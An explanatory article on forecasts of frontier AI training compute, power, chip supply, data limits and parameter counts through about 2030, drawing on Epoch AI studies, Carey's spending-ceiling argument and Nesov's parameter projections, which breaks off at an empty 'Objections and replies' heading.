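| Scenario | Cost of computing falls tenfold in | Extra years from specialized chips | Fast growth lasts about | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | almost none | 8 more years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 | 12 more years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 more years | 0.05 |

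Each scenario is a probability distribution over possible dates. The weights combine the three distributions into a single prior, which is the distribution the authors chose before running the simulation.

To simulate one path, the program resampled the models released since 2010 and fitted a fast growth rate to them, then resampled the older models and fitted a slow rate. It averaged the slow rate with the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, because the old data alone were too noisy. Then it drew a reversion date from the prior and calculated compute for each later year, moving gradually from the fast rate to the slow one. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the median compute at each date.

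For 2030, the median was 10^28.67 FLOP (about 4.7e28), with a range from 10^26.71 to 10^29.47 (5.1e26 to 3e29). The median is about 90 times the bottom of the range, while the top is only 6 times the median. This is expected, because the model allows growth to revert to a slower rate but not to move to a faster one. The medians imply growth of 3.6 times a year from 2025 to 2030, 2.4 times a year in the 2030s and 1.9 times a year in the 2040s.

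A weight, w, controls the change from fast to slow growth. In the published formula, with R as the reversion date:

w = exp(−½ × [(t − 2022) / (R − 2022)]²)

The growth rate at date t is the fast rate to the power w multiplied by the slow rate to the power 1 − w, so growth is at the fast rate when w = 1. Epoch AI wrote that w is one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives e^−0.5, or 0.61. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, compute would then be growing by a factor of 2.4 a year at that date instead of 2.1. The difference is small compared with the range of the results.

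The shape of the formula matters more, because it builds in a gradual slowdown that a reader wouldn't expect from the scenario descriptions alone. The three scenarios describe fast growth that lasts another 8, 12 or 18 years, but w starts falling right after 2022. With a reversion date of 2030, growth slows from 4x to 3.3x a year by 2026.

The published equations start every path from the same 2022 value and add no random scatter for individual models. The range is therefore closer to a confidence interval for the trend than to a prediction interval for the largest training run of 2030. Unlike an ordinary regression, it does include uncertainty about when the trend will slow.

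### The case for extrapolating, and the limit set by spending

Extending a past trend takes no account of what companies plan or what chips cost. The best argument for it is that a trend that has been steady for many years already reflects the combined effect of many causes, many of which nobody could forecast separately. Epoch AI has broken the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. The number of chips in a run grew by about 1.7 times a year, the length of runs by 1.5 times and the speed of each chip by 1.4 times. Together with small effects from missing data, these account for total growth of about 4.2 times a year. Each part depends on many separate decisions by chip designers, investors and AI developers, so a surprise in one can be offset by another.

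In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that compute trends have predictive value, because the trends follow from hardware economics and investors have their own money at stake. They also want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in the trends, since extrapolation alone won't.

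Past data give the method some support. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 in 2020 and applied growth of 4 to 5 times a year. That gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2e25. This isn't a fair test, because the data behind the growth rate included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found rates between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, depending on the definition. Those rates would have given 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP for GPT-4. The 2e25 estimate falls inside that range, but the range is nearly a factor of nine wide after less than three years.

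The main objection to extending a past trend is that spending on training can't grow faster than the economy for long. In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months, or growing more than tenfold a year. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend but expected it could continue for several more years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how many years it could continue.

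Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the largest project at the time, had cost about $10 million. Computing was getting ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, far too slowly to offset the growth in compute, so the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey set the spending ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. At that rate, the largest project would reach the ceiling in 5 to 6 years. A private company with a ceiling of $20 billion would reach it in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would add only 3 to 4 years. Carey concluded that the compute trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

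Carey's footnotes mistakenly use the number of years per tenfold increase where the formula needs the number of tenfold increases per year. With this corrected, the trend reaches the $200 billion limit sooner, in 4.5 to 5.5 years. The conclusion still holds because, under exponential growth, such details have little effect on the date. Doubling the limit would delay it by only about four months.

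*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's CSET, made the same argument with cloud prices. At Google's rates, a model on OpenAI's trend line would have cost over $450 million to train at the end of 2021. With prices unchanged, the cost would pass US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The report also compared the trend with the supply of chips. By the end of 2025, a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If the supply were ten times larger than estimated, that point would come only a year later.

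Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly, and they suspected that it had already begun to slow. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line implied for its release date. Their argument rules out sustaining one particular growth rate over a long period, but it can't establish what the slower rate will be or when each slowdown will come.

The same reasoning applies if compute grows fivefold each year, but the dates are later. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs are growing 3.5-fold each year, or about 280-fold over four and a half years. At that rate, if the largest run in mid-2025 cost $500 million (an illustrative figure), the largest run in January 2030 would cost about $140 billion.

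Growth can also pause well before money runs out, because developers find better uses for their chips. In October 2025, a researcher told Transformer that the big companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods before committing to long runs.

For now, leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their combined use grew 5 times a year while the world's total grew 2.5 times, they would be using all of it in about two years. As their share rises, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production, and speeding that up would take "dramatic economic changes" because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.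 The largest training run could still grow faster than its developer's total compute for a while if the developer gave it a larger share of the chips or ran it for longer.

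## What do chips, power, data and money say about compute by 2030?

A projection can also start from what a training run needs. The analyst estimates how much electricity, how many chips and how much data one developer could obtain by a given year, converts each amount into FLOP, and takes the smallest result as the limit. This method can use information such as power companies' building plans, but it needs far more assumptions than extrapolating a trend.

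In August 2024, Epoch AI published the best-known calculation of this kind, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The largest training runs had reached about 5e25 FLOP and were growing about 4 times a year. Six more years at that rate would bring them to 2e29 FLOP, and Epoch AI asked whether any physical constraint would prevent this. The table shows the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030. The ranges are 80% intervals, except the one for a single campus.

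| Constraint | What one developer could use | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power at many sites across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | A run of up to nine months | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

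### Power for a run of 2e29 FLOP

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the run needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. It would need much less than 5,000 times the power, because Epoch AI expected chips to do 4 times as much arithmetic per watt by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long:

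4 × 2 × 3 = 24

5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 208

208 × 27 megawatts ≈ 5.6 GW, or roughly 6 GW

The power estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of the training run. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days to train, and the calculation implies a run about three times as long, or 216 days. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same amount of training would need about 17 GW of power.

Six gigawatts at one site would exceed the combined capacity of all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the US, which was about 5 GW in 2024. Epoch AI thought that a single campus of 1 to 5 GW was possible by 2030. The low end matched a contract that Amazon had signed with a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end matched a campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning. A 5 GW campus could complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP if it was used for nothing else for more than 300 days.

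A developer can also split a run among data centres in different regions, which process separate parts of each batch of data and then exchange results. To estimate the power available this way, Epoch AI assumed that US data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest AI company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 GW. Uncertainty about each step widens the estimate to between 2 and 45 GW. The network links between sites would allow 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, so they are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

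These figures include only the growth in power supply that utilities and analysts were already forecasting, but a developer could pay for more. Building gas plants to power all its chips would have added only about 20% to its hardware costs in 2024, and Epoch AI expected power to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Time is a bigger problem than money, because new transmission lines in the US take about ten years and new power plants have recently waited about five years for a grid connection.

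### Chips, data and latency

Chip supply was the next tightest constraint. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had plenty of capacity to make the processors themselves. Packaging capacity had been growing by 30 to 100% a year, so Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow at the same rate, with new chips getting 44% faster each year. It also assumed that one developer would get 10 to 40% of the world's chips, use about a fifth of those to serve customers, and train a model on the rest for two to nine months. In the median case, the training run would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

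The estimate for data depends on a rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, that a developer gets the most from its compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. The indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens of text without duplicates. A model trained on all of it would have 25 trillion parameters by this rule, and the usual formula gives:

6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion = 7.5e28 FLOP

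That falls short of 2e29, so a developer would also need images, video or audio. Epoch AI's range for all human-made data runs from 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model with twice the data also has twice the parameters and takes four times the compute, so this 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in FLOP. Epoch AI left out data written by AI models, which could extend the supply but might take as much compute to generate as to train on.

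Latency limits a run because some steps must happen in order. Training software adjusts the parameters after each batch of tokens, so it must finish one batch before it starts the next. Within a batch, each layer of the model must wait for the previous layer. Extra chips can't remove these waits, and larger batches help only up to a point. With batches of 60 million tokens and the delays inside a single 2024 server, the largest model that could finish training in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters and take 6e31 FLOP. Delays between servers reduce the compute to about 7e30 FLOP, which is still far above 2e29.

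### Feasible does not mean expected

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint to limit them. Such a model would exceed GPT-4 in training compute by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. "Likely" may be a little strong, because the range for power across many sites has a midpoint of 2e29 on a logarithmic scale, which suggests roughly even odds that power would allow a run that large. The argument for "likely" is that the power assumptions were cautious, since developers can pay for new power plants if they plan three to five years ahead.

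Epoch AI concluded that a determined developer could carry out a 2e29 FLOP training run by 2030. It briefly discussed whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for the cluster, but left that question outside the study. Quoting 2e29 FLOP as a forecast for 2030 omits the condition that a company chooses to spend that much.

The 2024 study's central case allocates 26% of the world's AI capacity to a single training run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the actual share for a frontier run at about 2.5%. Using ten times that share is physically possible, but a developer would need many more of the world's chips and would have to take most of them away from customers and experiments.

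### How the assumptions have held up

The study's chip assumptions have held up well. Multiplying its growth in chip output by its growth in chip speed gives annual growth in new computing capacity of 1.9 to 2.9 times. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold increase in 2023. The study also correctly identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists both as the limits on AI chip production in 2025.

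Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the total stock of chips, including those sold in earlier years, has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth has slowed recently. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives Epoch AI's figure for the year to mid-2026 as 2.6 times, measured by peak speed on 8-bit numbers. This slowdown is expected, because if sales grow 2.5 times a year for long enough, the stock will grow at the same rate.

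Even at the slower pace, there should be enough chips. The 2024 study reckoned that the world would need something like 100 million H100-equivalents for one developer to carry out a run of 2e29 FLOP with a fifth of them. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch AI data that put the world on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. (They appear to mean H100-equivalents.)

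Power for AI has grown faster than the study assumed. It assumed that AI data centres in the US would grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that AI data centres worldwide were using about 29.6 GW by late 2025. If half of that was in the US, a share Epoch AI has assumed in its own projections, US data centres were using about half the 2030 figure after two years. The comparison is rough, because only 11.8 GW of the Stanford total went to the chips and the two estimates may treat the rest differently.

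Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. If that growth continued from Colossus 2, which had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 65 million in January 2030. It could perform roughly 2e29 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. But to stay on this trend, someone would have to build a site with the equivalent of about 6 million H100s by January 2028, well above the 3.7 million planned for Meta's Hyperion.

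A lack of data has not stopped training compute from growing so far. The largest training sets known in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and *ÜberWeb* includes a model trained on 36 trillion. Epoch AI now thinks that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that training data in general won't, partly because reinforcement learning uses compute to generate its own data.

Revenue has changed the most. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that a new model earning more than $20 billion in its first year would help persuade investors to pay for much larger runs. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by February 2026 the company as a whole had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August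 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x a year for OpenAI.

Investors have also been willing to lend. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing it. Broadcom and Google, which both profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stop. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

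The companies paying for compute, however, have less room for error than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The plans depend on revenue continuing to grow very fast.

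### Later forecasts

In 2025, Epoch AI published a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation for the electricity industry. The paper estimates how much power the largest training runs will draw if training compute keeps growing 4 to 5 times a year, whereas the 2024 study estimated how much power a developer could obtain. More efficient chips and longer runs both reduce the power needed, so the calculation divides growth in compute by growth in energy efficiency and in run length. For example, if compute grew 4.5 times a year, energy efficiency 1.4 times and run length 1.15 times, power would grow 2.8 times a year.

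The largest training runs have already exceeded 100 megawatts, and a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI forecasts that the largest in 2030 will likely draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Those two figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the forecast. The published range for growth in power draw is 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. However, the white paper does not model the supply of power in detail, and it warns that so much growth may not be feasible, especially at the upper end.

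*AI in 2030* covers compute, money, data, chips and energy together. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If the largest model in 2025 was Grok 4, that comes to about 5e29 FLOP, 2.5 times the amount the 2024 study called feasible. The clusters would cost around $200 billion. Epoch AI presents these numbers as extrapolations of current trends but also argues that the trends will probably continue, so the numbers are closer to a forecast than a pure projection.

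*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over most AI research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much compute the companies in that scenario would have. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65 times a year. The world's stock of AI compute would then grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The leading company's share of that stock would also grow by about half each year, so its compute would grow 3.4 times a year. Dean assumed about 40% of that company's compute would go to training runs until 2027, and projected runs of 1e27 FLOP by May 2025, 4e27 by February 2026 and 2e28 by March 2027.

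Dean's chip projections have been accurate so far. He projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents for 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of that year, of which perhaps 16 million were operating. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.7 million over the year, an average of about 1 million.

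The largest known training run of 2025, Grok 4, was about half the size that Dean expected by May. No developer has disclosed anything close to 4e27 FLOP since, though larger runs may have gone undisclosed. Dean's projected training run sizes depend on chip production, chip ownership and how companies use their chips. He labeled the sections on the first two as informed forecasts, but called the section on use "a best guess not an informed forecast".

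### How long can training outgrow the supply of chips?

Training compute has been growing by a factor of about 5 a year, and new chip capacity by about 2.5. If total capacity also grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the largest training run's share of it would double each year, from 2.5% in 2025 to 5% in 2026, 10% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 40% in 2029. The share would pass 26%, the central figure in the 2024 study, in early 2029.

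Longer runs get more arithmetic out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. While that continues, the share of chips needs to grow only about 1.4 times a year instead of doubling. But a very long run wastes money because chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts later can overtake one still partway through an older run. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months and expects the trend to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

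If runs stop getting longer in May 2027, the largest run would reach 26% of world capacity around the end of 2029. From then on, training compute could grow only about as fast as chip supply, unless developers used a larger share for one run.

Individual developers could run short of compute well before that. OpenAI probably had more compute than any of its rivals at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts its share of the world's operating supply at 10 to 15%. A training run that needed 10% of world capacity would therefore have taken most or all of OpenAI's chips. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use,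 but the company does not say how much of that went to training.

A developer that wants to keep up the pace must therefore also increase its share of the world's chips, which can't go on for long. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and grew only a third faster than the world total, Epoch AI calculates that they would have about 80% within five years. Once they could no longer increase their share, growing fourfold each year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year.

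The size of the largest training run in 2030 depends heavily on its share of world capacity. By a rough calculation, if the largest run grew only 2.5 times a year from Grok 4 onward, it would reach about 3e28 FLOP in January 2030. If its share of world capacity also rose from 2.5% to 26%, it would reach about 3e29 FLOP. Extending the full trend of 5 times a year gives 7e29 FLOP.

### Lead times and spending plans

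Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute will slow because larger projects take longer to build. Investors don't know what the next tenfold increase will earn, so they prefer to fund one step and see the returns before deciding on the next. A small developer can rent chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. A project of around $300 billion may need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait for returns.

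OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made this argument, and that amount was growing about 2.2 times a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Accounting for the longer lead times, Epoch AI's best guess was 2035. Training compute could still grow 5 times a year for another one or two years if developers used a larger fraction of their chips for training.

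Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the same risk for a buyer of compute. As reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*, he said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027 and its revenue then came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Misjudging revenue growth by a single year would be enough to bankrupt the company.

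No slowdown is visible yet. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025 and above the 2.2-fold growth in the argument. Some projects are also moving faster than Epoch AI expected. It had cited Hyperion as an example of a long lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects the site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Growth will be harder to sustain when developers need chip factories that nobody has started to build.

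OpenAI's plans also suggest slower growth later in the decade. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts the company's reported spending forecasts through 2030 from dollars into FLOP, assuming that computing keeps getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate. On that assumption, OpenAI's compute for research and training would grow at about its past pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

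Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable AI. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. This length has grown exponentially alongside compute. If the two growth rates stay proportional, the slowdown would mean that agents reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that progress in training methods depends on compute for experiments and not on researchers' labour, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up this progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. The spending forecasts also predate the revenue growth of 2026, so they may be too low.

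### Published figures for 2030

All the figures below are projected values. Some are FLOP in one training run, and others are power or the price of a developer's chips. The last column shows what kind of claim each figure is.

| Source | Figure for 2030 | Method | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Largest run: 4.7e28 FLOP (5.1e26 to 3e29) | Past trends with a gradual slowdown | Projection |
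| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Largest run: up to about 2e29 FLOP | Limits from power, chips, data and latency | Feasibility estimate |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | Power for the largest run: 4 to 16 GW | Compute trend, adjusted for efficiency and run length | Forecast |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | All AI data centres worldwide: over 100 GW | Trends in chip production and capital spending, with outside estimates | Projection, described as plausible |
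| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030*, 2025 | Largest models: 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion | Current trends, checked against possible obstacles | Forecast |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's compute: still worth less than $1 trillion, a level it reaches around 2035 | Spending trend, slowed by longer lead times | Forecast |

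## How are future parameter counts projected?

Training compute alone does not determine model size, because a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of data. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. A model with 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would have taken about the same amount. Anyone who projects model size therefore has to assume how developers will divide compute between parameters and data. For mixture-of-experts models, they also have to assume how many parameters will be inactive for each token.

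### From compute to active parameters

The usual assumption is a fixed number of training tokens per active parameter. Putting that into the rule for training compute gives:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × (tokens per parameter × active parameters)

Solving for the active parameters:

active parameters = √(training compute ÷ (6 × tokens per parameter))

Because of the square root, a hundred times the compute gives a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as many tokens. The square root also dampens errors, so if the assumed number of tokens per parameter is four times too low, the projected model is only twice as large as it should be.

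Researchers estimate the number of tokens per parameter by training small models of different sizes with the same compute, finding which size has the lowest loss, and repeating this with larger budgets. Meta did this with budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) extrapolates the result to 3.8e25 FLOP and gets 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments had suggested about 20.

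Such extrapolations can diverge quickly. *Skaling* (2026) compares several at 2e25 FLOP, only ten times the compute its data covers. At that scale, a law of the form DeepMind used gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the alternatives give 20 to 40. The higher ratio would make the model three to four times smaller.

### A worked case: 240 trillion parameters in 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, projected in 2026 that the largest models would have 10 trillion total parameters that year, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion (1,400 trillion) in 2031.

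Nesov starts his projection with electrical power. He expects a leading developer to have 10 gigawatts of computing hardware by the end of 2027 and to use 3 gigawatts of it for pre-training. Three months of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation would then provide about 2e28 FLOP.

Next comes sparsity, which here means total parameters divided by active parameters. Nesov assumes a sparsity of 30 for 2028. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained mixture-of-experts models at several levels of sparsity and found that, for a given compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for more tokens. From their charts, Nesov reads that the best number of tokens per active parameter is 3 times the dense value at 8x sparsity and 6 times at 30x. He takes 40 as the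 dense value, from Meta's experiments, so the ratios are 120 and 240. For 2028:

√(2e28 ÷ (6 × 240)) = 3.73 trillion active parameters

At 240 tokens each, that model would need about 900 trillion training tokens. Nesov assumes that developers will have only 200 trillion unique tokens, so they will be short by a factor of 4.5. A developer can deal with this by going through the data more than once (each pass is called an epoch) or by training a larger model on fewer tokens. Nesov splits the shortfall equally between the two. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.12, so the model gets 2.12 times as many active parameters and trains for about 2.1 epochs:

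3.73 trillion × 2.12 = 7.9 trillion active parameters

7.9 trillion × 30 ≈ 240 trillion total parameters

The projected total depends heavily on the assumed sparsity. At 8x sparsity and 120 tokens per parameter, the same 2e28 FLOP would train 5.3 trillion active parameters on 630 trillion tokens. That is 3.2 times the available data, and this shortage raises the active parameter count to 9.4 trillion. The total is then 75 trillion parameters, less than a third of Nesov's figure, although the model does more arithmetic per token.

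### The limit set by memory

A model also has to fit in the memory of the hardware that serves it. When that hardware serves many users at once, it has to read nearly all of the weights from memory for each new token, so a model that takes up more memory tends to respond more slowly.

Nesov sets aside half of the memory for weights and half for data about the users' conversations. He stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, so a rack of chips with 110 terabytes of memory can hold 110 trillion parameters. A larger model needs several racks, and each token passes through them in turn:

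time per pass = (number of racks + 1) × (time to read all of a chip's memory) ÷ 2

He targets 80 tokens a second per user and assumes that predicting several tokens at once will triple the speed, so a pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chips should read their whole memory in about 13 milliseconds, which allows four racks and about 440 trillion parameters, enough for the 240 trillion parameter model. On Nvidia's GB200 racks, which each have 14 terabytes of slower memory, the limit is two racks and 27 trillion parameters.

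| Year | Pre-training compute | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory limit on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3e27 FLOP | 8 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6e27 FLOP | 8 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2e28 FLOP | 30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8e28 FLOP | 30 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
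| 2030 | 1e29 FLOP | 30 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2e29 FLOP | 30 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | not estimated |

Most of the projected increase from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 comes from a change in sparsity and a shortage of data. Compute grows 15-fold, which by the square-root formula makes the model about 3.9 times as large. The change in sparsity multiplies the total by another 2.7, and the data shortage by 2.1. Together these give a factor of about 22, which differs from the projected 24-fold increase because of rounding.

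### How should a developer handle a shortage of data?

The equal split between repeating data and enlarging the model is one of the least certain steps. If the developer made up the whole shortage by repeating data, the 2028 model would stay at 3.7 trillion active parameters and have about 110 trillion in total. If the developer went through the data only once, the model would need nearly 17 trillion active parameters and 500 trillion in total to use 2e28 FLOP, which would exceed even the memory limit.

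Nesov bases the split on a May 2026 paper that he thinks can be read as vaguely suggesting it. Research from 2026 has produced mixed findings. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that, for a fixed amount of unique data, the best model size and the best number of epochs each grow roughly as the square root of compute. It also finds that the loss stops improving after five or six epochs.

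This gives a smaller model than Nesov's rule, though the two sound similar. The best runs used 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, compared with about 25 when all the data was fresh. In the formula, this drop makes the model at most 1.25 times as large, compared with 2.1 times under Nesov's rule. The 2028 model would then have at most about 140 trillion parameters. The gap widens with more compute, because under Nesov's rule the active parameters grow as compute to the power of three quarters once data runs short.

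*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends adding parameters and cutting epochs at high compute, because the damage from repetition accelerates. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that the best model size levels off and that spending ever more compute on the same data eventually calls for a smaller model. These disagreements are hard to settle with small experiments. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* used around a billion unique tokens, while Nesov applies his rule to 200 trillion.

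Repeating data may also make sparsity less useful. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense ones; that is, they learn more of what is specific to the training text and less that carries over to new text. The largest model tested had 8.5 billion parameters. Nesov's 2031 model would combine 30x sparsity with 3.9 epochs. If the effect persists at that scale, a developer would have reason to choose a denser model with far fewer total parameters.

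### Documented inputs and guesses

The best-documented inputs are the specifications of chips already on sale and the scaling experiments, but the experiments were far smaller than the projected training runs. The 2028 run would use 2 million times as much compute as Meta's largest experiment and 20 million times as much as the largest by Abnar and colleagues. Abnar and colleagues also left out memory and communication overhead, which could rise with sparsity. They found that more sparsity raises the best total parameter count and lowers the best active count. The direction of that result seems reliable, since *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds the same at all five budgets it tested. The factors of 3 and 6 are much less certain at 2e28 FLOP.

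Other inputs are Nesov's own assumptions, including the 200 trillion unique tokens, the 30x sparsity and the share of a company's hardware that goes to one run. The compute for the 2031 model comes from Feynman, the Nvidia chip generation after Rubin, and he also had to guess Feynman's speed and power draw.

Nesov's sizes for existing models are also guesses. He thinks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is probably on the scale of his 2026 entry and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was probably near his 2025 figure of 7.2 trillion total parameters, but neither company has disclosed a size. He calculated these figures by applying the same formula to estimated compute, so they aren't evidence that the formula works. The 10 trillion for 2026 is at best an estimate, and the figures for later years are projections.

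Other size estimates for the same generation of models differ widely. One researcher used GPT-5.5's knowledge of obscure facts to estimate that it had 9.7 trillion parameters, close to Nesov's 10 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis after removing ambiguous questions and correcting the scoring, and got about 1.5 trillion. They regard the difference as a sign of problems with the original method and don't present the lower number as the true size.

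### Objections and replies

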